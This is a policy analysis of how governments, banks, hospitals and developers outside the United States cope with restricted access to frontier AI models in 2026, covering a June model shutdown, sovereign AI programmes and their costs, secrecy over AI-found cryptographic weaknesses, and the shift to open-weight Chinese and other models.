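The models were still offline when the G7 leaders met at Evian in mid-June. French President Emmanuel Macron met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the sidelines, and European leaders also met Trump together with the heads of several AI companies. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the directive. Apart from some talk of a trusted-partner scheme, the meeting produced little for countries that had lost access.

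NATO held its summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. EU institutions had been openly demanding access to Mythos, but Stanciuc expected the official programme to barely mention it and the argument to stay in informal talks. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, told Politico that NATO had to adapt to AI, and that every capability open to adversaries was also open to allies if they moved first. This holds only for allies that can get the models, and NATO members' promise to defend one another does not cover access to them.

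Control over access to frontier models gave Washington something to bargain with. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, while the White House was restricting their access to those models. The EU also sent a delegation to Washington to settle the terms of a technology dialogue that should include the models. Regnier insisted that European legislation was "not up for negotiation", which suggests that some people feared it was.

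The evidence for political pressure over models is indirect, though. No public evidence shows that American officials offered the EU Mythos in return for softer AI rules, or that joining Pax Silica earned any country a place on an access list. The evidence is clearer for chips, because the Gulf states had to promise investment and drop Chinese equipment to get them. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help to set the controls, instead of having "something that gets imposed".

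### Banks and their supervisors in India, Singapore and Europe

Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called an emergency meeting with the central bank, the National Payments Corporation (which runs the country's shared payment systems) and CERT-In (the national computer emergency response team). ORF Middle East reports that she called the threat "unprecedented" and told banks to share intelligence about attacks in real time.

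India had no access at that point. The White House soon blocked Anthropic's proposal to expand the programme from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and a shortage of computing power, but relented before the June expansion. India then appeared on the reported list of countries with new members. Since Anthropic did not name the members, it is unclear whether CERT-In and the big Indian banks are among them.

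Singapore's central bank also called in the heads of the major banks. Singapore is rich and technically able, but on 5 May a senior minister of state, Tan Kiat How, told parliament with unusual frankness that the government had no direct access to Mythos and that Singaporeans should not assume they would always get frontier models early.

European supervisors disagreed about the remedy. Germany's Bundesbank publicly called for European access, while the Swiss regulator, FINMA, warned that uncontrolled, broad availability of such models would itself be a "systemic risk". Both positions make sense for a supervisor, which wants its own banks to have the model but wants to keep it from attackers. Neither supervisor could compel Anthropic to do anything, and both had to judge whether banks were ready for attacks using a model that the supervisors could not examine.

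The best evidence of how much a shut-out defender loses comes from the joint British and American tests of Kimi K3. In one of them, ExploitBench, a model tries to write working attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models averaged 20. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so those models were fairly close to what vetted partners get and outsiders don't, rather than to what the public can buy.

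A bank's security team mostly needs to find flaws, decide which ones matter and fix them, and a weaker model may do much of that. The gap in the models' ability to write attacks matters most when the team is deciding which flaws are urgent, since a working attack is the most convincing proof.

### Hospitals, utilities, universities and researchers

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations such as hospitals and water plants had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Two of the signatories also decide who may use the strongest defensive tools.

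Most small institutions need money and staff before they need access to Mythos. Woodward and Rogoyski note that frontier models already find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A water utility with one IT technician and 400 unpatched flaws gains little from learning of another. RUSI also notes that the attention on frontier models draws effort away from basic measures such as proper login controls and resistance to phishing. An American utility can look to the help promised in Trump's June order, while a Portuguese or Ghanaian one has to hope that a company's subsidy reaches it.

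Universities lose the ability to check the companies' claims. A research group that doubts Anthropic's account of what Mythos can do has to ask Anthropic for access, on Anthropic's terms. According to RUSI, security researchers who do get access have complained that they don't understand what type they have or how far they may go in testing a model. Chips are a second obstacle in some countries. BIS seems to have removed the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders when it repealed most of the rule in November. A Malaysian university that wants advanced chips now depends on its supplier getting a licence.

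### Who heard first about the weakened cryptography

In recent months, researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies describe "close consultation on what to disclose and when". They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

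On 2 December, the NSA and two other American bodies told the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. They named no algorithms and said they saw no immediate, widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on the same day the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

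In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, said his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms, and he said that questions about why the details were secret were "for NSA". Britain's place inside the trust tier gave it knowledge that it could not share with its own banks.

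A day after the American notice, the European Commission said it shared the concern, and German authorities did not rule out shortening their deadlines for the switch, according to Claessens (2026), in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*. It is unclear whether either had any information beyond the public statement. Independent cryptographers, who would normally check such a result, were still waiting to do so. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the American government should brief them and let them talk, and that its spokesperson should be NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, rather than the NSA.

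There is a reasonable case for the secrecy, because a flaw in the mathematics cannot be patched quickly and naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to look. Anthropic did publish less dangerous results. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened form of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The companies also say the remedy is already public, since the new standards do not share the weakness.

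A bank in São Paulo that knows it must replace its cryptography still doesn't know what to replace first. Insiders are following different timetables. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, while the NCSC, which also knows of the discovery, has kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Soghoian warns that carrying out a major upgrade in a panic is expensive, and outsiders are the most likely to pay for this because they can't tell which timetable fits their own risk.

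The NSA also has a conflict of interest in keeping this secret, because part of its job is to read foreign communications. According to Soghoian's account of a Reuters report from 6 December, the agency has already made the companies stop their AI research on cryptography and has proposed rules for future work. УНН's *Европу беспокоит возможный контроль США над шифрованием из-за ИИ* (2026), citing Politico, reports that European experts fear depending on American intelligence for knowledge about their own encryption. They have no evidence that the NSA is exploiting the weakness and no way to check.

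## Building national AI as a response to exclusion

Governments that can't count on foreign AI can try to build their own. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Supporters call this sovereign AI, meaning control over some or all of the chips, data centres, models and data that a country depends on.

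Fear of a cut-off is only one reason governments build national AI. They also want jobs, investment and models that handle their own languages well, and CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, adds soft power to the list. A Korean-language model makes sense even if Washington never cuts anyone off again. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) still traces most of these motives to dependence, arguing that a country cannot fully protect its data or get culturally suitable systems while foreigners own and run the underlying technology. That seems too strong for language, since a university can adapt a foreign open-weight model to Swahili without anyone's permission, but it describes the data problem fairly.

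### What a country can control at each layer

The term "sovereign AI" covers several kinds of purchase with very different prices. The costs below come from Woodward and Rogoyski, except the price per chip, which is their price for a 100,000-chip cluster divided by 100,000.

| Layer | What a country can control | Rough cost | Foreign dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The use of chips it has already bought | $30,000–50,000 per chip in a large cluster | American designs, Taiwanese factories and, for many buyers, US licences |
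| Data centres | The site, the power supply and physical security | Nearly $40 billion for one gigawatt | Imported servers and networking, and often an American operator |
| Training | Small and medium-sized models | Under $10 million to adapt an existing model; hundreds of millions for a frontier programme | Chips, and usually a foreign model to start from |
| Running models | Which model runs, for whom and on what data | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions | Chips, and whoever publishes the next model |
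| Data | Nearly everything | Modest, mostly legal and administrative | Little, unless the data sits with a foreign cloud company |
| Skilled people | Education, research posts and pay | Tens of millions a year for testing and training staff | Emigration to American companies |

Chips are the hardest part of national AI to produce domestically. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine any such project outside China doing without American technology in the near term. Even in South Korea, a rich country with its own chip industry, a consortium led by SK Telecom trained its 519-billion-parameter model, A.X K1, on Nvidia H200s. The consortium's members include Rebellions, a Korean designer of AI chips.

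A country has less control over a data centre on its soil if a foreign company runs it. Oracle operates the Abu Dhabi government's "sovereign" AI cloud, which has more than 4,000 recent Nvidia chips and a budget of $3.54 billion, according to the CNAS index. The data stays in the emirate, which meets one need, but Oracle is subject to American law. CNAS concludes that projects like this shift a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

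Data is the layer that governments can control most cheaply and completely, because they already hold their own court rulings, health records and archives. It is also the layer they neglect most. Only 9% of the projects in the index involve national datasets or data sharing, while 59% involve infrastructure. Announcing a data centre attracts more publicity than cleaning up an archive, though the archive may do more for a national-language model.

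Many countries train good researchers and then lose them. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites a count by the think tank MacroPolo that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and that most of the decline is recent. That gives other countries a better chance of keeping their researchers, if they have computers for those researchers to work on.

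### The cost of keeping up with the frontier

The cost of a frontier training run grows about 3.5 times a year, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that a frontier model will cost $1–3 billion in late 2027. Chips account for half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a model, and research staff for most of the rest. A 100,000-chip cluster costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts of power, and developers replace the chips within a few years as better ones arrive.

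Matching an old model gets cheaper just as reliably. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, a factor of about 2.8 a year. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than $10 million to match in 2026.

This year's best model cost 3.5 times as much to train as last year's, and matching last year's model now costs 2.8 times less than training it did. Together, these rates mean that a country can match last year's frontier for roughly a tenth of the cost of this year's, and the frontier of two years ago for roughly a hundredth. If a frontier training run costs $1 billion in 2027, matching the 2026 frontier that year would cost around $100 million, and matching the 2025 frontier around $10 million.

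The cost of staying one year behind the frontier grows 3.5-fold each year because the frontier keeps moving. It rises from $100 million in 2027 to $350 million in 2028 and more than $1.2 billion in 2029. At that rate, a country that holds its budget flat falls about half a year further behind every year.

The real position is probably worse than these figures suggest, because they leave out failed experiments and assume that everyone has the latest algorithms, many of which the leading companies keep secret. However, Woodward and Rogoyski think growth in frontier training may be slowing as power, money and data run short. A slowdown would make it cheaper to pursue the leaders but would not let a latecomer catch up.

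Countries could pool their money, but a joint effort by allied democracies to reach the frontier would cost something like $500 billion over four years, more than three times what the UAE has reportedly put into AI since early 2024. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is less ambitious and probably more realistic. It concedes that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but argues that they can preserve meaningful choices by acting together.

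### What the Sovereign AI Index counts

Most statements about national AI programmes rely on a single dataset, CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026). It includes a project if a government has backed it with a formal document and a material contribution, has tied it to a national interest, and is paying for infrastructure, a model or data. Speeches and vague partnership announcements don't count. Projects must date from December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, or later. Computing infrastructure must be in the country or region, but models and data can be hosted elsewhere. The index excludes the United States and China.

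The index's financial thresholds are low, at $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data, so that poorer countries are included. The University of Cape Town's shared computing centre qualifies with a grant of about $4.2 million to serve some 100 researchers in its first year. It counts as one project, as does Abu Dhabi's cloud, which has more than 800 times the budget.

Sovereign AI looks much more widespread when measured by the number of projects than by the money invested. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders for about 90%. Outside that group, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, and 40% of the countries in the index have just one project. These totals overstate committed spending, because CNAS counts announced plans along with signed contracts and money already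 spent. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* also finds that many national efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise.

In the index's first edition, from April, about 70% of projects had at least one foreign partner. By the August update the share had fallen to 63%, and four-fifths of those projects involved an American company. About half of the new projects since January disclosed no foreign partner, which might be a sign that countries are becoming more self-reliant.

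The 37% of projects without a declared foreign partner should be read as an upper limit on independence, because some entries appear to leave out foreign chip suppliers. CNAS's rules treat the maker of a project's main hardware as a partner, but the entry for South Korea's A.X K1 lists only Korean partners and mentions the Nvidia chips under technical specifications. The entry for 1HealthAI, Spain's planned health-research supercomputer, lists Spanish and EU partners and doesn't specify the type of chip, though a Spanish company is unlikely to supply the chips.

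National model projects have had modest success. About 40% of the model projects in the index now train their models from scratch, a new high. Two-thirds of those models have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted one of the models trained from scratch, Switzerland's Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and it did so better than a version of Meta's much better-funded Llama. Few governments work on more than one or two layers. CNAS names India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan among the handful with working programmes in computing, models and data.

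### Five programmes and their results

The largest programmes differ more in strategy than in their remaining dependence, which is on American chips in every case.

| Place | Plan | Results by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024; a five-gigawatt campus | The Falcon family of open-weight models; a working government cloud run by Oracle |
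| Saudi Arabia | More than $100 billion through the state-backed company Humain; 2,200 megawatts of data centres | Arabic-language models; most of the data-centre capacity still to come |
| European Union | €200 billion in public and private money; four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each | Smaller public supercomputers; the gigafactories remain plans |
| India | Subsidised computing and models for Indian languages | 11 projects, the most of any country; Sarvam's models in use in health and education |
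| Japan | Selected domestic models and computing as a fallback | Second only to the UAE in a two-country lead on disclosed spending, with no frontier model |

The UAE has bought the most hardware by accepting the most conditions from the United States, including limits on its dealings with China. Its models are less impressive than its spending. K2-Think, one of its national models, builds on Qwen, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore's national model also builds on Qwen.

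Saudi Arabia's plan has the widest gap between announcement and delivery. At about $40 billion a gigawatt, the planned 2.2 gigawatts would cost most of Humain's $100 billion. The 35,000 chips that Washington licensed for Humain in November 2025 would draw only a few per cent of that power.

Europe's problem is scale. Five gigafactories would hold about 500,000 chips, fewer than the roughly 550,000 already at Colossus 2, a single site belonging to Elon Musk's AI company. European industry also pays roughly twice the American price for electricity, which raises the cost of every training run, and the gigafactories would still rely on imported chips. They won't produce a rival to GPT-6.2 by themselves, but they could be worth building for European researchers and for companies that need computing under European law.

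India has spent far less and achieved more everyday use, because it judges its models by whether a clinic or a school can use them in Hindi or Tamil. It still needs outside money and chips, and the UAE is financing one of its supercomputers. Sarvam offers very little protection against a cut-off from the best cyber models, but India may have the best of the five strategies for providing useful public services in languages that American companies neglect.

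### Before and after the June shutdown

All five programmes were under way before the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. The UAE and Saudi Arabia agreed their main chip deals in 2025, and the European Commission launched its €200 billion plan the same year. Britain's programme, which includes an open-weight national model due in late 2026, also predates the shutdown.

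Graylin and Rosenwasser describe a rapid response to the order. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open GLM-5.2 the next day, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model a day after that. The Japanese company Sakana marketed its Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. But training a model takes longer than a day or two, so the developers must have had these models ready. The shutdown changed the timing and marketing more than the models themselves.

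There is little hard evidence that the shutdown caused new state programmes. CNAS's figures run only to June 2026, so governments had announced nearly all of the 41 projects from the first half of the year before the order. That total was also down from 51 in the previous half-year. CNAS does find that more countries were training models from scratch because they feared being cut off, so that fear predated the order.

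The events of June strengthened the argument for spending on national AI. Before then, a finance minister could dismiss a sudden American cut-off as hypothetical. Afterwards, Macron could warn that European governments must not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight, and point to June as an example. Budgets tend to follow such arguments by a year or more, so December is too early to conclude that June had no effect.

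### Four scenarios for dependent states

How much a country should spend on building its own AI depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and his two colleagues at Carnegie sort the possibilities by how fast the frontier advances and by the frontier premium, the gap between the best models and cheap or open alternatives.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
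| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

Chokepoint World is the most dangerous scenario for outsiders. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy, partly because developers learn to block distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers). The United States keeps its lead in chips, and its models move further ahead of China's. Washington then has the means and the motive to restrict the best systems. Allied government agencies might get access through a tier, but the public would get very little.

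A national training programme is nearly useless as a response to exclusion, because a model a year or two behind the frontier is far behind. The three Carnegie researchers suggest that the best option for some countries is a position in the AI supply chain, or some other form of mutual dependence, that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

In the other three worlds, the strategy follows fairly directly from the conditions. If progress is slow but the best models stay well ahead, a country has time to negotiate for a good access tier and build local capacity. If cheap models are nearly as good as the best, access stops being the problem and the gains go to whoever uses AI well. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) makes this case for middle powers in general, arguing that they can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. If cheap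 models are nearly as good and progress is also fast, adoption becomes urgent, because every rival has powerful AI too and slow institutions fall behind quickly.

AI progress in 2026 has been fast, and the advantage of frontier access varies with the task. It is much larger for writing cyberattacks than for drafting letters or ordinary coding, so a tax office and a national cyber agency in the same country may need different strategies.

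Winter-Levy and his colleagues recommend supply-chain leverage as the most robust option across the scenarios, and they cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as the sort of investment whose benefits come decades later. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also recommends specialising in one part of the supply chain, as one of four approaches. The Netherlands is an existing example, since ASML makes the lithography machines that every leading chip factory needs.

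Control of a supply chokepoint did not protect any country from the June shutdown. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan lost Fable 5 at the same moment as Portugal and Peru. The shutdown was perhaps too short to be a proper test, and the leverage may have influenced Washington's later willingness to restore foreign access. But a Dutch threat to withhold lithography machines would be hard to believe, because it would hurt ASML first and the machines contain American parts. China can more credibly threaten to withhold refined rare earths, because it is their main source. Most countries have no comparable leverage, and acquiring it takes decades and considerable luck.

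Some strategies instead aim to make a cut-off expensive for the companies. Forethought, a research group, suggests that middle powers host secure data centres for frontier developers in return for guaranteed access, use so much AI that losing them as customers would hurt the developers, and buy shares once the developers go public. The first two might well make Anthropic or OpenAI lobby harder for their foreign customers. Neither would have helped in June, when the order was based on the user's nationality, regardless of where the computers were, and overrode the company's obvious wish to keep selling.

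The competition economist Cristina Caffarra argues in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that combining Europe's industrial data and expertise with American models is "a recipe for further capture". A German machine-tool maker that feeds its know-how into an American model does lose some of its bargaining power, but it may lose more if it refuses and a Korean competitor accepts. Her warning is strongest for deals that are hard to leave, such as exclusive contracts, and weaker where a company can switch models.

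### Whether running models at home is enough

Inference sovereignty is the form of national AI that most countries can afford, and many analysts think it is the form that matters. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most of AI's economic value, and nearly all the legal exposure, comes from running models, while most of the announced funding goes into training them. They also cite the Tony Blair Institute's view that countries will fall behind mainly by failing to use the AI available to them.

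Building national AI mainly gives a country time. Models on its own machines would keep working after an order like the one in June. If the United States also stopped selling it chips, its existing chips would still work for years, though they would become slower relative to newer ones. A government can plan for this decline and negotiate during it.

The hardware bill is manageable. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 linked chips to run Kimi K3, which would cost roughly $2–3 million at the cluster prices above. Serving ministries, hospitals and utilities at the same time would take many such installations, which brings the estimate to tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A smaller model could do much of the work and would cost far less. To serve a whole economy, including every business that now pays for ChatGPT, a country would need a budget closer to those of the Gulf states.

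A government also needs to hold the weights itself. If it uses an open model through a foreign hosting company, it still depends on a foreign supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing the weights locally, keeping enough chips to run them, and regularly practising the switch away from a foreign service. Software built around one model often breaks with another, and practice lets a hospital, for example, find these faults before it is forced to switch.

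Running models domestically is a partial answer for cyber defence. A weaker model can do much of the routine work, but a defender facing attackers with stronger systems is still at a disadvantage, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe trailing capability as "a floor, not parity". An installed model also does not improve, so each year the country needs somebody to publish a better one and has no way to make them do so.

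Britain has bought nearly everything on the list of affordable measures. It is spending £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and its AI Security Institute can test models that most governments never see. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British users still lost access to Fable 5 in June, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the remaining exposure for a country this well equipped is mainly diplomatic.

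## Turning to open-weight models

Most countries that can't train a strong model can still download one. This costs far less than a national training programme, and a university or small company can do it without its government's help. The user gets a copy that nobody else can switch off, controls where its data goes, can retrain the model, and usually has a lower bill. The user still depends on suppliers abroad for chips and new versions of the model.

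### What a download gives an excluded user

How many of these benefits a user gets depends on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Who can cut it off | Where the data goes | What the user pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the user's own chips | Nobody, though a government can block the sale of more chips | It stays with the user | Chips, power and staff, busy or idle |
| At a cloud company | The cloud company or a government with power over it | To the cloud company | Each use |
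| On the developer's own service | The developer or its government | To the developer, often in China | Each use, usually at a low price |

The cheapest way to use an open-weight model often gives the user the least independence. A hospital in Jakarta that sends its questions to DeepSeek's service pays very little, but it has replaced an American supplier that could cut it off with a Chinese one that could do the same. If the hospital buys chips and runs the model itself, its patients' records stay in the building. However, it pays for the chips even when they are idle at night, so each answer may cost more than DeepSeek would have charged.

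Users can train an open-weight model further on their own examples, such as court rulings or recordings in a local language. Munga (2026) points out in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that the provider of a closed model controls how far customers can customise it. Most open-weight developers keep their source code private, so users can change the model but can't rebuild it. The American institute Ai2, however, publishes its OLMo models with their code and information about the training data.

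Chips are an obstacle mainly for the strongest models. Kimi K3 needs a cluster of at least 64 chips, but models with fewer than a billion weights can run on a laptop or phone, and they account for 83% of all downloads from the hosting site Hugging Face, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Skills are a wider problem, because somebody has to install any model, test it, secure it and repair the software around it when a new version behaves differently.

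Users also need to check a model's licence, because terms vary. More than 80% of Chinese models with over 20 billion weights have fairly permissive licences that allow commercial use, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's August figures. But some newer licences are stricter. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, found that some now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

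### The June releases and the models since

Some developers aimed their June releases at users alarmed by the American shutdown. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software with almost no conditions, and promised access without borders, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Rio de Janeiro's city government built its own model on Alibaba's Qwen.

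Sakana made a narrower promise for Fugu Ultra, that it would free customers from the risk of export controls. Customers who use it as an online service still depend on Sakana and on Japanese law. Even the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers abroad to use open-weight models. Palantir sells software that works with other companies' models, so it loses nothing if they switch.

The stronger Chinese releases came later. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July, and Alibaba followed in August with Qwen3.8-27B, which won users' approval on Hugging Face faster than any earlier model. In 2026, the largest open model that Chinese companies released each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, while the largest American one usually had fewer than 130 billion.

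Users who distrust both Beijing and Washington now have a large European model to consider. In late October, the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (The Next Web, October 2026).

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative to the Chinese models. Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of Ergo on two coding tests. Ergo is therefore a respectable fallback for people who won't use a Chinese model, but not the best fallback available.

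### How far behind the open models are

凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn review, puts the best open models two to five months behind the best closed ones, measured by how long an open model took to reach a similar score on a composite ranking. In some uses, the open models cost about a tenth as much.

On DeepSWE, a software engineering test that runs every model in the same agent framework, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved more than 70%. GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 at designing a web page from a single request. GLM-5.2's list price was $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5, so a business that builds ordinary websites would need a good reason to pay for Fable 5.

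These comparisons slightly understate how far the open models lag, because Fable 5 dates from June and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. Measuring the lag in months is awkward too, since three months means more in a year when models improve quickly. The open models also trail much further in some fields, especially writing cyberattacks, as the British and American tests of Kimi K3 showed in July.

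A score also can't capture everything about a model's behaviour. The House committees warn that Chinese models can differ from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Running a model locally keeps the data private but doesn't remove this risk. A company may not even know it is exposed, because developers can adapt and rename a model before building it into another product.

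### Whether restriction causes the switch

Many commentators think American restrictions are driving users to Chinese models. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that European and Asian customers now look for less erratic suppliers and that China is the only real alternative. Graylin and Rosenwasser make a similar case. If they are right, use of open models should have grown faster after 12 June 2026, and users at risk of exclusion should have switched more than Americans did.

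Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, then widened their lead. The June shutdown can't explain this, because the download data end in March 2026. Hugging Face's spring review, published that same month, put the Chinese share of downloads at 41%, ahead of the American share (Hugging Face, 2026).

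Developers using OpenRouter, a service that sends their requests to whichever model they choose, were also switching early. Chinese open-weight models carried less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of the traffic among its top models when Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote on 1 July. Nearly all of that rise must have come before the shutdown, which had begun less than three weeks earlier. OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market, because a company that only wants Claude or GPT can buy it directly.

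Models built on Qwen give a rough before-and-after series. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted over 100,000 of them on Hugging Face in March. The total passed 150,000 by mid-August and 170,000 by the end of November. That is about 10,000 a month over the period that includes the shutdown and about 6,000 a month afterwards. The totals are rounded, so the slowdown may be smaller than it looks, but they show no lasting surge. (Alibaba's own count is above 300,000, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*, so figures from different counters shouldn't go into one series.)

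Download totals are a poor measure of what people decided in June. Qwen models had more than three billion downloads in the six months to mid-August, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's. But no model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. Many downloads come from software that fetches an old, small model every time it starts, while a French ministry that replaced Claude with GLM-5.2 would add only one download.

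#### Price and customisation

American companies are a useful comparison because, although they lost Fable 5 for the same 18 days as everyone else, they had little reason to expect that Washington would shut them out for being foreign. Many have still adopted Chinese models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) lists Airbnb, Perplexity, DoorDash and the legal services firm Harvey among the users. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, according to a CNBC report that Slashdot reposted.

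The House committees found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption, although they had reason to look for sinister explanations. They also concluded that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative at the price and quality the market wanted.

*占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* reports a UBS estimate from June that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way. Many now use "model routing", sending easy tasks to a cheap model and saving the expensive one for hard reasoning or important code. Output from Anthropic's most expensive model cost ten times as much as output from its cheapest. A company that routes this way soon tries the Chinese models, which are cheaper still. Open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests on the hosting platform Vercel in June, and cost is enough to explain much of that.

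Excluding people from American models does not always end their demand for them, even when they have free alternatives at home. American companies exclude Chinese users most firmly, and those users have the best supply of local open models. Yet MacCarthy reports that American models are still popular among Chinese researchers and company experts, who reach them through proxies abroad.

Price and customisation probably explain most of the measured switch to open-weight models. Exclusion may still have an effect that these figures don't capture, because governments and large companies change suppliers slowly and often keep the old one as well. No prominent survey has covered what users who lost access in June did next.

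Satellite navigation is a good reason to take the slow effect seriously. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski note that this possibility was enough for Europe to fund its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Counting GPS receivers in the early 2000s would not have revealed that Europe was moving away from GPS.

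American restrictions may also have changed the supply of models. Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest that chip controls forced Chinese companies to build cheaper, open products and give them away. Luong finds that openness has helped Chinese companies stay close to the frontier despite limited computing power, because wide use leads outsiders to improve the models. But publishing weights also gained the companies customers and the government influence, so the companies might well have done it without the restrictions.

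### Developers in Africa

Munga, who works on Africa at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that many African developers have moved from closed American models to open Chinese ones because of affordability, access and control. Her main example is Sunflower, a multilingual Ugandan model. Its developer built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3, then used Gemma, Google's open-weight model, for newer work. Gemma's smaller versions cost about the same to train as Qwen 3 and need less computing power to run. They also fit on phones and can handle speech, which matters where many people can't read well.

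The Foreign Policy article that Munga cites for this change appeared on 8 June, four days before the shutdown. The developer switched from a Chinese model to an American one because it suited the job better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that African users have picked a side. Munga thinks these users are choosing what China offers, and that better American products could change their choice.

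One Ugandan developer can't represent all of Africa, and Munga argues from examples and other people's reporting, not from a survey of her own. But her argument is plausible for most small developers. They have no use for an American trust tier that would give them a stronger hacking model, and a closed model billed by the request may cost more than their users can pay. They would still be outside the frontier if the US lifted every restriction.

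### China's offer and the American one

On 17 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, said that Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation and invited every country to join. The same day, the G7 ended a summit in France where it had discussed access to American models for "trusted partners". *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) presents these as two diverging systems, one offering cheap or free models and the other selective access.

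The United States also offers packages of chips, cloud services and models through its American AI Exports Program. China's free models come without the chips to run them, and Huawei had few to spare when the head of BIS testified in 2025. A ministry in Ghana that wants an advice service for farmers could download Qwen without asking anyone's permission. If it also wanted a data centre, it would have to find a chip supplier, and the chips would probably be American. The American programme could supply both the model and the hardware, but only after a group of companies proposed Ghana as a target and Washington agreed to help.

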